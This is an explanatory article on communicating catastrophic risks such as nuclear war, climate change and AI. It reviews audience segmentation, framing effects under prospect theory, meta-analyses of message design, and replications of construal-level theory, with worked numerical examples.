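Suppose 200 people rate from 1 to 7 how much nuclear war worries them and how important it is to prevent one. The answers to each question average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.25, so an answer of 4 is standardised to (4 − 5) / 1.25 = −0.8. The two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.64. Adding each person's standardised answers and dividing by √2 gives a single component that keeps 82% of the variation. The analyst drops the other 18%, which is the difference between a person's two answers.

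Suppose the software then finds a worried group with 80% of the people, centred on 0.57, and an unworried group with 20%, centred on −2.26. Both have a standard deviation of 0.6. The typical worried person answers about 5.5 to each of the original questions, and the typical unworried person answers 3.

Ann answers 4 to both questions, so her component is −1.13. That is 2.83 standard deviations from the worried centre and 1.89 from the unworried one. At those distances the bell curve has 0.018 and 0.169 of its full height. Multiplying by the size of each group gives 0.8 × 0.018 = 0.015 for the worried and 0.2 × 0.169 = 0.034 for the unworried. Ann's probability of being unworried is 0.034 / (0.015 + 0.034), or about 70%, so the software assigns her to the unworried group.

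Ben answers 4 and 5, one point away from Ann on one question. His component is −0.57, and his distances from the two groups are the reverse of hers. The calculation gives 0.8 × 0.169 = 0.135 for the worried group and 0.2 × 0.018 = 0.004 for the unworried group, so Ben is 97% likely to be worried.

An analyst can choose between one group and two by comparing their BIC values, where lower is better. In a typical sample of 200 people with this pattern, −2 log L is about 667 for one group and 556 for two. BIC adds log 200, or 5.3, for each parameter. One group has two parameters, an average and a spread. Two groups with the same spread have four, since they need two averages, one spread and the proportion of people in the first group. BIC is therefore 667 + 2 × 5.3 = 678 for one group and 556 + 4 × 5.3 = 577 for two, so the analyst would report two.

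### Groups cut out of a continuum

The lower BIC shows that a single bell curve describes these 200 people badly, but not that there are two kinds of people. A sum of bell curves can approximate nearly any smooth shape, so if worry trails off gradually on one side, with no gap anywhere, the analysis will still favour two or more groups, and with enough respondents it will favour many.

Maibach and colleagues say that the Six Americas form a continuum, and they entered the segments into their analysis of policy support as a single number, from 1 for the Dismissive to 6 for the Alarmed. The 41% therefore supports a six-step scale of concern as much as it supports six distinct audiences. A campaigner might do equally well by adding up a few survey answers and talking about people who are more or less worried.

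The Disengaged fit the scale least well, and they are the best argument for dividing people into groups. Their involvement is low, yet those who gave an answer rated the danger to future generations as high as the scale allows, slightly higher than the Alarmed did. Probably few of them answered, because so many of the Disengaged choose "don't know". A single scale would put a person with no opinion next to a person with a moderate one, and the two need different things from a leaflet.

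The number of groups in "six Americas" is also partly a matter of judgment. Maibach and colleagues tried only five, six and seven groups. Seven had the best BIC, but they chose six because the difference was small and the six groups were easier to interpret. This is a sensible reason for people who have to explain the groups to campaigners.

### Five groups in the Netherlands

The same problem is easier to see in a recent Dutch study that carried climate segmentation over to the energy transition, the replacement of fossil fuels with cleaner sources. Jonkman, Burgers and colleagues (2026), in *From alarmed optimists to dismissive pessimists*, analysed a September 2022 survey with twelve questions on climate concern, beliefs, values, personal responsibility and efficacy. They named their five groups after two things, how concerned people are and whether they expect action to work:

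| Group | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Alarmed optimists | 22% |
| Alarmed pessimists | 24% |
| Concerned optimists | 29% |
| Cautious pessimists | 16% |
| Dismissive pessimists | 9% |

The two alarmed groups are about equally worried, but they differ by some 2 points out of 7 on whether enough governments are likely to act. This matters to communicators because telling an alarmed pessimist how bad things are repeats what that person already believes.

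The statistical evidence for five groups was mixed. BIC, which weighs a model's fit against its complexity, improved by 373 when Jonkman and colleagues added a sixth group, and it kept improving up to nine, the most they tried. They stopped at five because another statistical test found no significant gain from a sixth group, and because five made sense to them. But people fell less cleanly into groups with five than with any other number they tried. Earlier researchers had found four groups when they put the same twelve questions to people in more than 20 European countries. Jonkman and colleagues acknowledge that five is a good description of their data, not the true number.

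Jonkman and colleagues' groups predicted things that the twelve questions had not asked about. Adding the groups to age, education, politics and trust in the media raised the share of explained differences by about 8 percentage points on average, with gains ranging from 1 to 29. But after allowing for background and politics, the split between optimists and pessimists made no large or consistent difference across the outcomes. Compared with alarmed optimists, for instance, alarmed pessimists scored only 0.21 points out of 7 lower on support for offshore wind, while dismissive pessimists scored 1.58 points lower.

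The sample is another reason for caution. Jonkman and colleagues started with 5,614 completed questionnaires and kept 2,010 after removing people who rushed, ticked the same answer throughout or failed attention checks. People with little interest in energy may well be the most likely to do those things, which might help explain why no Dutch group resembles the Disengaged.

The division between hope and despair matters in the United States, even though the four-question test cannot detect it. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), 69% of Democrats expected countries to do too little to avoid the worst effects, up from 51% in 2022. An Alarmed person who lost hope in those four years could still give the same answers about worry and harm, and so remain in the Alarmed group.

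### What the labels hide

People in the same segment can hold different beliefs, though a name such as "the Doubtful" encourages campaigners to imagine one typical person. The Doubtful of 2008 disagreed about whether the world was warming at all, and 49% of the Cautious thought people were causing the warming. Only about a quarter of the Alarmed had contacted an elected official in the past year, and their travel habits were much like everyone else's. The Dismissive opposed most climate policies but on average favoured more research on wind and solar power, so a campaign to fund that research would lose potential supporters if it left them out because of their label.

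The 15-question version also misclassifies some people. It put 84% of people in the same group as the full analysis did, but only 60% of the Doubtful. A campaigner who used it to decide who gets which leaflet would have sent the wrong one to two in five of the Doubtful. People near a boundary can change group without changing their minds much, as Ann would if she gave one answer a point higher.

As with Values Modes, the repeated surveys do not show how often people change segments, because each one uses a new sample. Researchers would have to survey the same people again to find out how long the segments recorded on a mailing list stay correct.

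### Beliefs compared with needs

If there is only one risk to talk about, sorting people by belief is cheaper than sorting them by need. Four free questions are enough to sort people by their beliefs about global warming, whereas Values Modes, which sorts them by need, grew out of a far longer questionnaire and belongs to a company. But a belief segmentation covers only the risk its questions are about. *Comparative analysis of Australian climate change and COVID-19 vaccine audience segments* reports that some Australians who are sceptical about climate science are enthusiastic about vaccines, so an organisation worried about both pandemics and climate change would need two segmentations. If Rose is right about needs, they carry over from one subject to the next.

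In either case, the larger expense comes after people have been sorted into audiences. Maibach and colleagues note that a campaign with several audiences has to divide its planning among them, and perhaps set up a team for each. They thought most organisations addressed everybody at once partly because those organisations couldn't or wouldn't pay for anything else.

Needs also appear to be steadier than beliefs. The share of Prospectors in Britain barely changed between 2007 and 2020, while the share of the Alarmed fell 7 points in little more than a year. This steadiness helps in planning a five-year campaign but makes it harder to judge whether the campaign worked, because a campaign about a risk is meant to change beliefs about it and has little hope of changing people's deepest needs.

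Dividing people by their beliefs about a risk helps communicators choose which claim to make, while dividing them by their needs helps in choosing which benefit to stress and who should speak. Leiserowitz and colleagues report that the Alarmed and Concerned most want to learn about solutions, while the Cautious and Doubtful want to know about causes and evidence. A Settler and a Pioneer who are both Alarmed may want the same facts from different people. Neither way of dividing an audience shows that each segment needs its own message. Maibach and colleagues suggested stories and a focus on health for both the Cautious and the Disengaged, and one leaflet could explain the evidence on the front and the solutions on the back.

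Black and Eiseman (2019), in *Climate Change Behaviours*, reviewed more than 100 studies for the Scottish Government. They found that campaigns based on segmentation had helped to raise awareness that the climate is changing and that people are causing it. These campaigns had done little to change long-term behaviour when they only provided information, and few studies had followed people for long. The useful questions for dividing people into segments also varied with the subject, so a segmentation that helps with recycling probably won't help with heating.

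One explanation comes from the 2008 survey, in which the six groups differed widely on rewarding companies that cut their emissions and punishing those that did not, but much less on household energy use and travel. Maibach and colleagues did not ask about bus routes or local grants, which affect what people do regardless of their beliefs. Black and Eiseman concluded that the Scottish Government should put less effort into persuading people to change their personal choices and more into building support for large public changes. Campaigners on nuclear weapons already focus on building support for policies, which is what belief segments predict best.

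## How the wording of a message changes judgement

Dividing an audience is only useful if different wordings lead people to different judgements. The most famous evidence that they can is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. The students could choose a programme that would certainly save 200 people, or one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the sure option.

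Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes worded as deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die. Under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the sure option this time, although its outcome was the same, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die.

People's preference between the certain programme and the gamble changed with the wording. This violates what Kahneman and Tversky (1984) call invariance, the rule that a rational choice should not depend on how the options are described. Neither preference is a mistake in itself, because both programmes save 200 people on average.

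### Why people gamble to avoid a loss

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. The phrase "will be saved" sets that point at 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while "will die" sets it at no deaths, so every victim is a loss. The reference point can also shift over an afternoon. A gambler who has lost $140 at the races can see a $10 bet on a long shot as a chance to win $140 or as a chance to break even, and the second view makes the bet more tempting.

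The theory adds that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before, and that losses hurt more than equal gains please. In 1992 the two psychologists fitted a formula to people's choices about money:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses

Here x is the size of the gain or loss and v(x) is how good or bad it feels. Applied to the disease problem, with probabilities taken at face value, it gives these scores:

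| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 = 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 93 |
| Deaths | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −439 | 2/3 × −2.25 × 600^0.88 = −418 |

The sure option scores higher when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble scores higher when they are described as deaths. This reversal comes entirely from the bend in the curve. The factor of 2.25 multiplies both options in the deaths version, so it cannot change their order. The factor matters when a single choice mixes gains with losses. For example, an even bet to win or lose $100 scores (57.5 − 129.5) / 2 = −36, which fits people's reluctance to accept fair bets.

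The two scores are proportionally closer in the deaths version than in the lives-saved version, yet the students' choices split slightly more unevenly in the deaths version. Tversky and Kahneman's argument that people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight helps to explain this. If a two-in-three chance counts as only 0.6, the gamble with 600 lives scores −376, much better than the sure loss.

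People give small probabilities too much weight, which matters more for catastrophes. Suppose a $10 levy would remove a 1% chance that a household loses $1,000 in a disaster. The levy scores −17.1, and the risk scores only −9.8 if the household takes the 1% at face value, so it would refuse to pay. It would pay if it weighted the 1% as more than about 1.7%, and the 1992 estimates put the weight at about 4%. But Tversky and Kahneman warn that the weighting behaves erratically near zero, where many catastrophic risks lie. A campaigner who presents a precaution as a certain loss is therefore relying on a response that is hard to predict.

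People also value removing a risk more than reducing it. Tversky and Kahneman report an experiment by other researchers on a vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as giving complete protection against one of two equally likely strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases. A nuclear campaigner could describe a treaty as ending one of two equally likely routes to war or as halving the danger. If the vaccine result carries over, the first description will win more support, though it may leave people feeling safer than they are.

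### How well the disease problem has held up

The framing effect is real but smaller than it was in the original 1981 experiment. Thirty-six research teams repeated that experiment for Klein, Ratliff and colleagues' *Investigating variation in replicability*. According to Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, the effect they found was probably between 53% and 67% of the original size. *To save or lose?* (2022) reports a variation of the problem that 102,830 people in 49 countries answered. The effect appeared in every country. The average h, a measure of the distance between two percentages, was 0.61, which is about the gap between 65% and 35%. The original gap, between 72% and 22%, gives an h of 1.05.

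To see how wording affected people once the question was no longer strange, Gaines asked 1,000 Americans in September and October 2020 to imagine running their state's pandemic policy, with 600 deaths a week at stake if all restrictions ended. The sure option was about 5 percentage points more popular when the outcomes were described as lives saved rather than deaths, a gap that chance could easily explain. But other results from the pandemic do not support the idea that people see through the wording when a danger is real to them. Most of the 11 other estimates that Gaines collected from 2020 were at least as large as the one from the 36 teams. In Gaines's own survey, the gap was about 20 points among people who knew somebody who had died of COVID, although there were too few of them to be sure of it.

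Gaines had also changed the wording slightly. The lives-saved option was to save "200 of those 600 people", which made it easier to see that 400 would die. The psychologist David Mandel had earlier argued that the original effect comes from loose language, because a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, and found that the effect remained when the wording was precise.

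Some psychologists accept the framing effect but doubt that a curved value function produces it. Their view, fuzzy-trace theory, is that people reduce the options to a gist. They prefer "some people will be saved" to "maybe some will be saved, maybe none", and "maybe nobody will die" to "some people will die". If the gamble no longer mentions its zero outcome, the two-in-three chance of saving nobody, prospect theory predicts the same effect, because a zero outcome adds nothing to an option's score. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the effect will disappear, because the contrast between "some" and "none" is gone. Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd found in the early 1990s that it largely disappeared, which suggests that people may take something much cruder from a message than the numbers in it.

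Showing people the combined outcomes of their choices can also remove an inconsistency. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make together, one about a gain and one about a loss, and 73% picked a pair of options that was plainly worse than another pair. When they combined each pair into a single bet and offered the bets to another 86 people, all 86 chose the better one.

### Why a leaflet is not a disease problem

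In the disease problem, people chose between a certainty and a gamble, and the wording changed how willing they were to take a risk. A leaflet normally recommends one action, for example by saying that a treaty will make our cities safer, or that our cities will be in more danger without it. Neither version offers a choice between a sure thing and a gamble, so the disease problem does not predict whether the promise or the warning will persuade more people. Prospect theory offers at most the general idea that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, and that idea has been a poor guide to persuasion.

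Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen collected experiments that compared advice worded as gains with advice worded as losses. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed their data. Across 165 comparisons and 50,780 participants, the average difference in persuasiveness was r = .016 (d of about 0.03) in favour of gains, and the confidence interval included zero.

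An average effect near zero could result from two large effects in opposite directions. Rothman and Salovey suggested in 1997 that gain wording should work better for prevention, such as using sunscreen, and loss wording for tests that might bring bad news, such as cancer screening. O'Keefe and Jensen later reviewed the two kinds of advice separately and found tiny differences in the predicted directions, with an r of about .03 for prevention and .04 for detection. Other researchers have proposed that the effect of wording depends on how risky people think the recommended behaviour is, but O'Keefe and Hoeken describe the evidence for that as less than clear.

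Loss wording can also make people anxious. *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* reports an experiment during the pandemic that tested messages in 48 languages on 15,929 people in 84 countries. One version told people that they could protect themselves and others by following the health advice, and the other that they could endanger themselves and others by ignoring it. The loss version made people more anxious and had little or no effect on their attitudes to policy, so campaigners who use it by default may be upsetting readers without any benefit.

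### Emphasis frames as weights

Most campaign messages are emphasis frames, and they need a different explanation. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman set one out in 2007, using a model from the psychology of attitudes:

Attitude = Σ v_i w_i

Each i is a consideration, such as safety or cost. v_i is how well the person thinks the proposal does on it, and w_i is how much it counts. The weights add up to 1, and a frame works by changing them.

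Suppose a government proposes requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a powerful AI system. Carla thinks the licence would prevent accidents, slow economic growth and give officials too much power. Her attitude to the proposal can range from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour).

| Consideration | Carla's rating (v) | Weight at first | Weight after a leaflet on accidents | Weight after a rival leaflet on growth as well |
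|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | +3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Growth | −2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Officials' power | −1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Attitude** | | **−0.30** | **+0.65** | **−0.10** |

At first Carla is mildly against the licence, because 3 × 0.30 − 2 × 0.50 − 1 × 0.20 = −0.30. The leaflet on accidents persuades her to support it without changing her beliefs about its effects. She still thinks it would slow growth, but she is now thinking less about growth.

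The same leaflet can increase opposition to a licence. Dan starts with Carla's weights and agrees with her about growth and officials, but he rates the licence −3 on accidents because he thinks it would let dangerous products pass as safe. When the leaflet leads him to give accidents more weight, his attitude falls from −2.10 to −2.35. The model therefore gives a reason for segmenting an audience that does not depend on psychological needs. Before drawing attention to a consideration, a campaigner has to know whether people think it counts for or against the proposal. Stressing a motive that the audience already has, which researchers call motivational matching, is a special case.

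Chong and Druckman say that a frame can work only if the consideration it emphasizes is available, meaning that the person already knows and understands it, and accessible, meaning that it comes to mind. People who think carefully also ask whether the consideration is a good reason. A warning about losing control of advanced AI may fail with somebody who has never come across the idea, because they have no existing consideration for the frame to emphasize, so the warning would first have to explain the idea.

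Explaining something persuades people by giving them information, which changes v or adds a row to the table. If a leaflet convinces Dan that licensing has made air travel safer, his rating on accidents might rise from −3 to +1, and his attitude from −2.10 to −0.90, even if the weights stay the same. In a 2015 working paper, Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus argued that this kind of information changes opinions more than emphasis does.

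### Rival frames and the passage of time

Carla's last column shows what the model predicts when both sides campaign. Two equally strong leaflets push her weights in opposite directions, and she ends up near where she began. Chong and Druckman found much the same in their experiments, but the quality of an argument mattered more than how often people heard it, and a weak argument could backfire when people also heard a strong opposing one.

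In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on their behaviour. In the more realistic experiments, where participants met competing frames, the effects were small. The typical framing experiment shows people one side of an argument and then asks what they think, but a campaign on a disputed policy can rarely keep its audience from hearing the other side.

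Political parties also take sides in real disputes. *Framing Effects* summarises a survey experiment that Bechtel and colleagues ran during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters who read a frame or a party's recommendation moved further towards their own party's existing position, whichever side the message supported. In some countries, opinion on nuclear weapons and AI is less divided along party lines, so framing may have more effect there, but that effect will shrink if the parties take sides.

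The effect of a frame also fades over time. In 2010 Chong and Druckman reported experiments in which people received opposing messages either together or days or weeks apart. The messages cancelled out when people received them together. When there was a gap, most people followed the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had thought hard about the first message tended to stick with the opinion they had formed.

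Suppose that Carla's shift of 0.95 halves every week. After three weeks it is only 0.12, which a new leaflet from the other side would easily outweigh, and after four weeks it is 0.06. If a vote is coming, an organisation that can afford only one round of leaflets should therefore send them just before it. Most catastrophic risks are not put to a vote on a set date, and a campaign that needs support to last for decades has to repeat its message or get people to think the issue through.

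### Thirty ways to word a message

Whether to describe gains or losses is only one of the choices that a writer faces. O'Keefe and Hoeken gathered the evidence on 30 such choices from 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. For each choice, they calculated the average difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of a message. The median of these averages was r = .10, or d = 0.20. On a scale like that of IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the more persuasive version would typically score 3 points higher.

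They also calculated a 95% prediction interval for each choice, which is more useful to campaigners than the average. A prediction interval gives the plausible range for the effect in the next study, on a new topic with a new audience, whereas a confidence interval concerns only the average effect. Campaigners can therefore use it to judge whether advice that is right on average is likely to be right for a particular campaign.

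| Choice | Average r in favour of the first option | Plausible range in a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides of the argument or one side | .00 | −.28 to .27 |
| Gain or loss wording | .02 | −.15 to .18 |
| Statistics or a story as evidence | .04 | −.31 to .39 |
| Narrative or non-narrative message | .07 | −.11 to .24 |
| Metaphor or literal language | .07 | −.12 to .25 |
| Specific or general recommendation | .10 | −.16 to .35 |
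| More or less evidence | .23 | .04 to .40 |

In 28 of the 30 cases, the range included both negative and positive effects, so the version that usually does better will sometimes do worse. If the effects of narrative follow a bell curve, a narrative message would do worse than a plain one in about one in five new applications. Gain wording would do better than loss wording about 58% of the time, which is not much more often than chance.

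O'Keefe and Hoeken tested whether averaging across audiences and topics hides larger and steadier effects, and found little sign of this. They recalculated the results for particular kinds of message and audience, and then for combinations of two such conditions. Even under the most favourable condition for each choice, the median gain was only .06 with one condition and .07 with two. The ranges hardly narrowed, and 97% of those for single conditions still included effects in both directions.

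This is a serious problem for anyone who expects tailoring to strengthen a weak effect, but the evidence is incomplete. Only 15 of the 30 choices had enough studies to examine even one condition. The conditions were also simple ones that researchers can code from a published article, such as the medium or the sex of the audience, so a person's deepest needs or beliefs about a risk might matter more. O'Keefe and Hoeken accept that subtler conditions could change their conclusion. But journals are less likely to print disappointing results, so the true averages may be even smaller than .10.

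Two versions of a leaflet can both convince many readers and still differ little in effect, so a small difference between messages does not mean that either is useless. A small difference can also decide a close vote.

### Choosing words without a rule

O'Keefe and Hoeken advise writers to choose the version that does better on average, since this takes no extra effort, but not to expect much from it or be surprised if it fails. Combining several such choices may not help either, because nobody has shown that their effects add up.

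Only two choices had a range that stayed above zero. One is a sales technique called disrupt-then-reframe, in which the seller says something odd, such as giving a price in pennies, and immediately adds that it is a bargain. It had the most dependable advantage, though the evidence comes from only 14 studies and 1,106 people, and the technique seems unsuited to a leaflet about nuclear war. The other is giving more evidence, which is a matter of substance more than wording. A campaigner with limited time would probably do better to find another good reason for the policy than to rewrite the opening sentence.

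For equivalence frames, an honest option is to print both versions, such as the chance of a disaster and the chance of avoiding it. This stops the writer from choosing the reader's reference point, but it does not make the wording neutral. Gaines gave some respondents a version that mentioned both deaths and lives saved, and they chose the sure option more often than people who read either version alone.

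The remaining option is to test the messages on their intended audience, which takes more people than most researchers have used. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that an experiment needs 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an r of .10. The median study in their collection had 161, which gives it roughly a one-in-four chance. To find which of two leaflets works better in each of three segments, a campaigner would need 780 people per segment, or 2,340 in all. Half of them should probably also see the other side's leaflet, and all of them should answer the questions again a few weeks later.

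## Does making a distant risk feel close lead people to act?

Campaigners who worry that a danger feels remote often try to present it as local, soon and personal. A nuclear campaign might replace its map of smoke over the northern hemisphere with a picture of empty shelves in the reader's own supermarket. Much of the theoretical support for this approach comes from construal-level theory (a construal is how a person mentally pictures something). Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, propose that people picture something more abstractly the more psychologically distant it is, whether in time, place, likelihood or social closeness.

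Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, use a friend's wedding to illustrate the idea that people think about why they do something when it is distant and how to do it when it is close. A year ahead, a guest thinks of love and well-dressed people. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

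Campaigners inferred that few people act on a distant catastrophe because it remains a vague idea. Their remedy, making the risk feel closer, works this way only if messages do make it feel closer, the closeness makes people think more concretely, and the concrete thinking leads them to act. The core of the theory is the link between closeness and concrete thinking, which Calderon and colleagues tested on an unusually large scale.

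### Tomorrow or next year

They ran the test in 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions, with 11,775 participants whose average age was under 22. Their questionnaire, the Behavior Identification Form, lists everyday activities with two descriptions of each. For locking a door, participants choose between the concrete "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract "securing the house". Picking more of the abstract descriptions is supposed to indicate more abstract thinking.

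Calderon and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance, and then to its near or far version. Two experiments closely repeated well-known studies. In 1998 Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing the activities tomorrow or next year. In 2006 Fujita and colleagues asked 68 New York students to imagine doing them in a new apartment about 3 miles away or over 3,000 miles away. Calderon and colleagues found no suitable studies to repeat for social closeness and likelihood, so they adapted the same design. A positive d supports the theory.

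| Distance | Near and far versions | Average number of abstract choices, near and far | d | d in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow, or next year | 9.09 and 9.41 of 19 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Place | A home just outside the participant's city, or outside a distant one | 8.31 and 8.41 of 13 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Social closeness | A person like the participant, or unlike | 10.60 and 9.28 of 25 | −0.27 | – |
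| Likelihood | A 95% chance of having to help a friend move, or 5% | 4.53 and 4.62 of 9 | 0.03 | – |

The original effect for time implies that the average person imagining next year makes more abstract choices than 82% of people imagining tomorrow. With an effect of 0.08, that figure is 53%, and with no effect it would be 50%. The confidence interval for time only just excluded zero, and the intervals for place and likelihood included zero.

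The result for social closeness contradicted the theory, since people chose more abstract descriptions for somebody like themselves. A fault in the questionnaire caused this. Separate raters found the abstract descriptions more positive than the concrete ones (d = 0.67), and participants tended to choose positive descriptions for a person they resembled. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect shrank from −0.27 to 0.006, which neither contradicted nor supported the theory. The same adjustment raised the effect of time to 0.12, which is still small.

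The early studies probably overstated the effect because they were small. When researchers split 32 people evenly into two groups, a difference is statistically significant only if d is at least about 0.72. If the true effect is 0.08, such a study can reach significance only by overestimating it about ninefold or more. Researchers would need 4,927 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and the median earlier experiment on this question had 70. A 2015 analysis of the published experiments found a medium-sized effect, but a 2024 reanalysis that corrected for missing negative results put it near zero.

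### The defence of the theory

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply in the same journal, attributes the replication's result to its methods: inattentive participants, people who answered in a non-native language, translations that lost the original meaning, and weak or confusing manipulations of distance.

Some participants were inattentive, but this does not explain much. When Calderon and colleagues asked participants afterwards what they had been told to imagine, 17% chose the wrong answer. Without those people, the estimate for time was still 0.08, although its interval now included zero, and the other estimates hardly changed. Poor translation is harder to rule out, but it should have produced larger effects in some languages than in others, and Calderon and colleagues found no sign that language or country mattered.

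The manipulations also appear to have been strong enough. People rated next year as much more distant than tomorrow (d = 0.98), and the gaps for the other three kinds of distance were larger. According to the reply, these ratings did not check the actual manipulations, and this objection has some merit. To avoid relying on memory, Calderon and colleagues had each participant rate the wording of an experiment they had not taken part in. The ratings therefore show how distant "next year" seems to someone new to the experiment, and are weaker evidence of how distant it seemed to someone imagining painting a room. But laboratories whose participants rated the gap as wider did not find larger effects.

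The best evidence for the theory comes from the reply, which presents a reanalysis of some of the same data and a new experiment. Both show that distance in time affects how abstractly people think. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* also reports an effect of time, using a design in which the same people consider both near and distant events. Time therefore probably makes some difference. But people in that design can compare the two versions, unlike someone who reads a single leaflet.

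The Behavior Identification Form can detect abstract thinking, since scores rose a great deal (d = 1.42) when researchers simply told people to think abstractly. But it covers only the contrast between why and how, whereas the theory also concerns, for example, how broadly people categorise things. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a separate project that did not depend on any one questionnaire, repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples 2.5 times as large, 6,513 people in all. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was below r = .10, or a d of about 0.2.

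*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary on the replication, argues against declaring that a theory has simply succeeded or failed. Campaigners don't need to settle that question, because even if the effect of time is real, a shift of a third of one answer out of 19 is too small to plan a campaign around.

### Local harms and climate action

Near messages could still work simply because people care about harm to themselves and their neighbours. There seems to be room for such messages on climate change. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* notes that people are more likely to expect climate change to harm others than themselves. This gap has persisted in the United States even though communities across the country have already suffered considerable damage.

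People can expect others to suffer more without thinking that the problem is far away. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, a review of research on distance and climate behaviour, describes interviews with 36 residents of North Frisia, on the German coast. The same person could see some aspects of climate change as close and others as distant, and could be ambivalent about a single aspect. A leaflet about warming in their own county may add little for the Alarmed.

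The evidence linking closeness to action comes mostly from surveys. *Climate Change From a Distance* reports two surveys and an experiment. In all three, people who felt that climate change was close did more for the environment and supported more climate policies. How abstractly people thought was a less reliable predictor. But manipulating distance or abstraction did not necessarily lead to greener behaviour.

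One explanation is that concern makes the problem feel close. People who worry about the climate read about local floods and notice warm winters, and they would also save energy and vote for climate policies. If this explains the survey results, making climate change feel close to unconcerned people may not make them more concerned or more likely to act.

Some experiments have found that describing local impacts persuades people. *Their Economy and Our Health* reports one that presented climate change as harming either public health or the economy, in either the United States or Indonesia. Americans saw more risk and supported climate policy more when the harm was in the United States, and this difference was larger for health than for the economy. When the harm was in Indonesia, the economic story was more persuasive than the health story. Stories about distant health harms may have backfired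 among people more dismissive of climate change.

The experiment is good evidence for telling Americans about harm to American health. It is weaker evidence that closeness itself caused the effect, because changing the country also changes who suffers and whose government has to respond. Americans might have responded less to Indonesian victims even if Indonesia had been next door. A local story is also an emphasis frame, so readers may have responded to its facts rather than its nearness. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have done more.

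Making the subject personal does not always lead people to act either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* compared many strategies in one experiment, including feedback on people's own carbon footprints, which environmental agencies and charities promote widely. The feedback did not change behaviour, although few climate messages are more personal. But the feedback was about the damage people cause, so this result does not show whether telling them about the damage they will suffer would change their behaviour.

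### Four outcomes in 63 countries

The largest test of wording that makes a risk feel close is a 63-country experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues, which tried 11 climate messages and exercises between July 2022 and July 2023. Everyone completed the same four outcome measures, so it is possible to see whether making climate change feel closer helped on each outcome. The comparison group read a passage from a literary text.

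| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Largest gain over the comparison group | What produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Four questions, scored from 0 to 100 | 2.3 points | Making climate change feel close |
| Support for policies | Nine questions, scored from 0 to 100 | 2.6 points | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation |
| Sharing information | Willingness to post a fact about meat, dairy and emissions | 12.1% | Stirring up negative emotions |
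| Effort | Pages of a tedious task, from 0 to 8, each of which planted a tree | None | – |

Making climate change feel close worked best on belief, the outcome that asks least of people. The gain was small, partly because the average participant already scored 85.7, which left little room for one. Vlasceanu and colleagues therefore also looked at people who had started out sceptical, estimating their starting belief statistically because they had not measured it. Making climate change feel close raised belief even among people whose estimated starting score was below 35, which is useful for anyone trying to reach the Doubtful or the Dismissive. Across the four outcomes, however, the effects of the 11 messages were largely limited to people who were not sceptics.

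The closeness exercise was one of the long ones that seemed to reduce tree planting, and its length may explain some of the reduction. But even after the researchers accounted for time, it was not among the five messages that did better, which included the scientific consensus and two messages based on what other people do or think.

The letter to a future generation succeeded, and it makes a distant person vivid without suggesting that the harm will come soon. Making the victims feel closer may therefore work in some cases where making the date feel closer does not, though the experiment was not designed to separate the two effects.

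### Concrete wording does not have to be near

The failed replication is somewhat encouraging for campaigners. If distance hardly affects how abstractly people think, a writer does not have to present a catastrophe as near in time or place to help readers picture it. A leaflet can describe a war on another continent in detail, including the ports that would close and the harvests that would fail. The claim that extinction from AI is too abstract to move anyone also needs its own evidence.

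Telling people how a distant risk would affect them is worthwhile when the effect is real and they don't already know about it. Suppose a region imports most of its wheat, and few residents have thought about what a distant nuclear war would do to the supply. A leaflet explaining this gives them a new reason to care, which could change their opinion whether or not the war feels any closer. Residents who already know this will gain much less from the leaflet.

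Claiming that a disaster is imminent is riskier. Nobody can predict when a nuclear war will happen, and a campaign that hints at one within five years will have to explain why it was wrong if none occurs. The gain is also modest, judging by the 63-country experiment.

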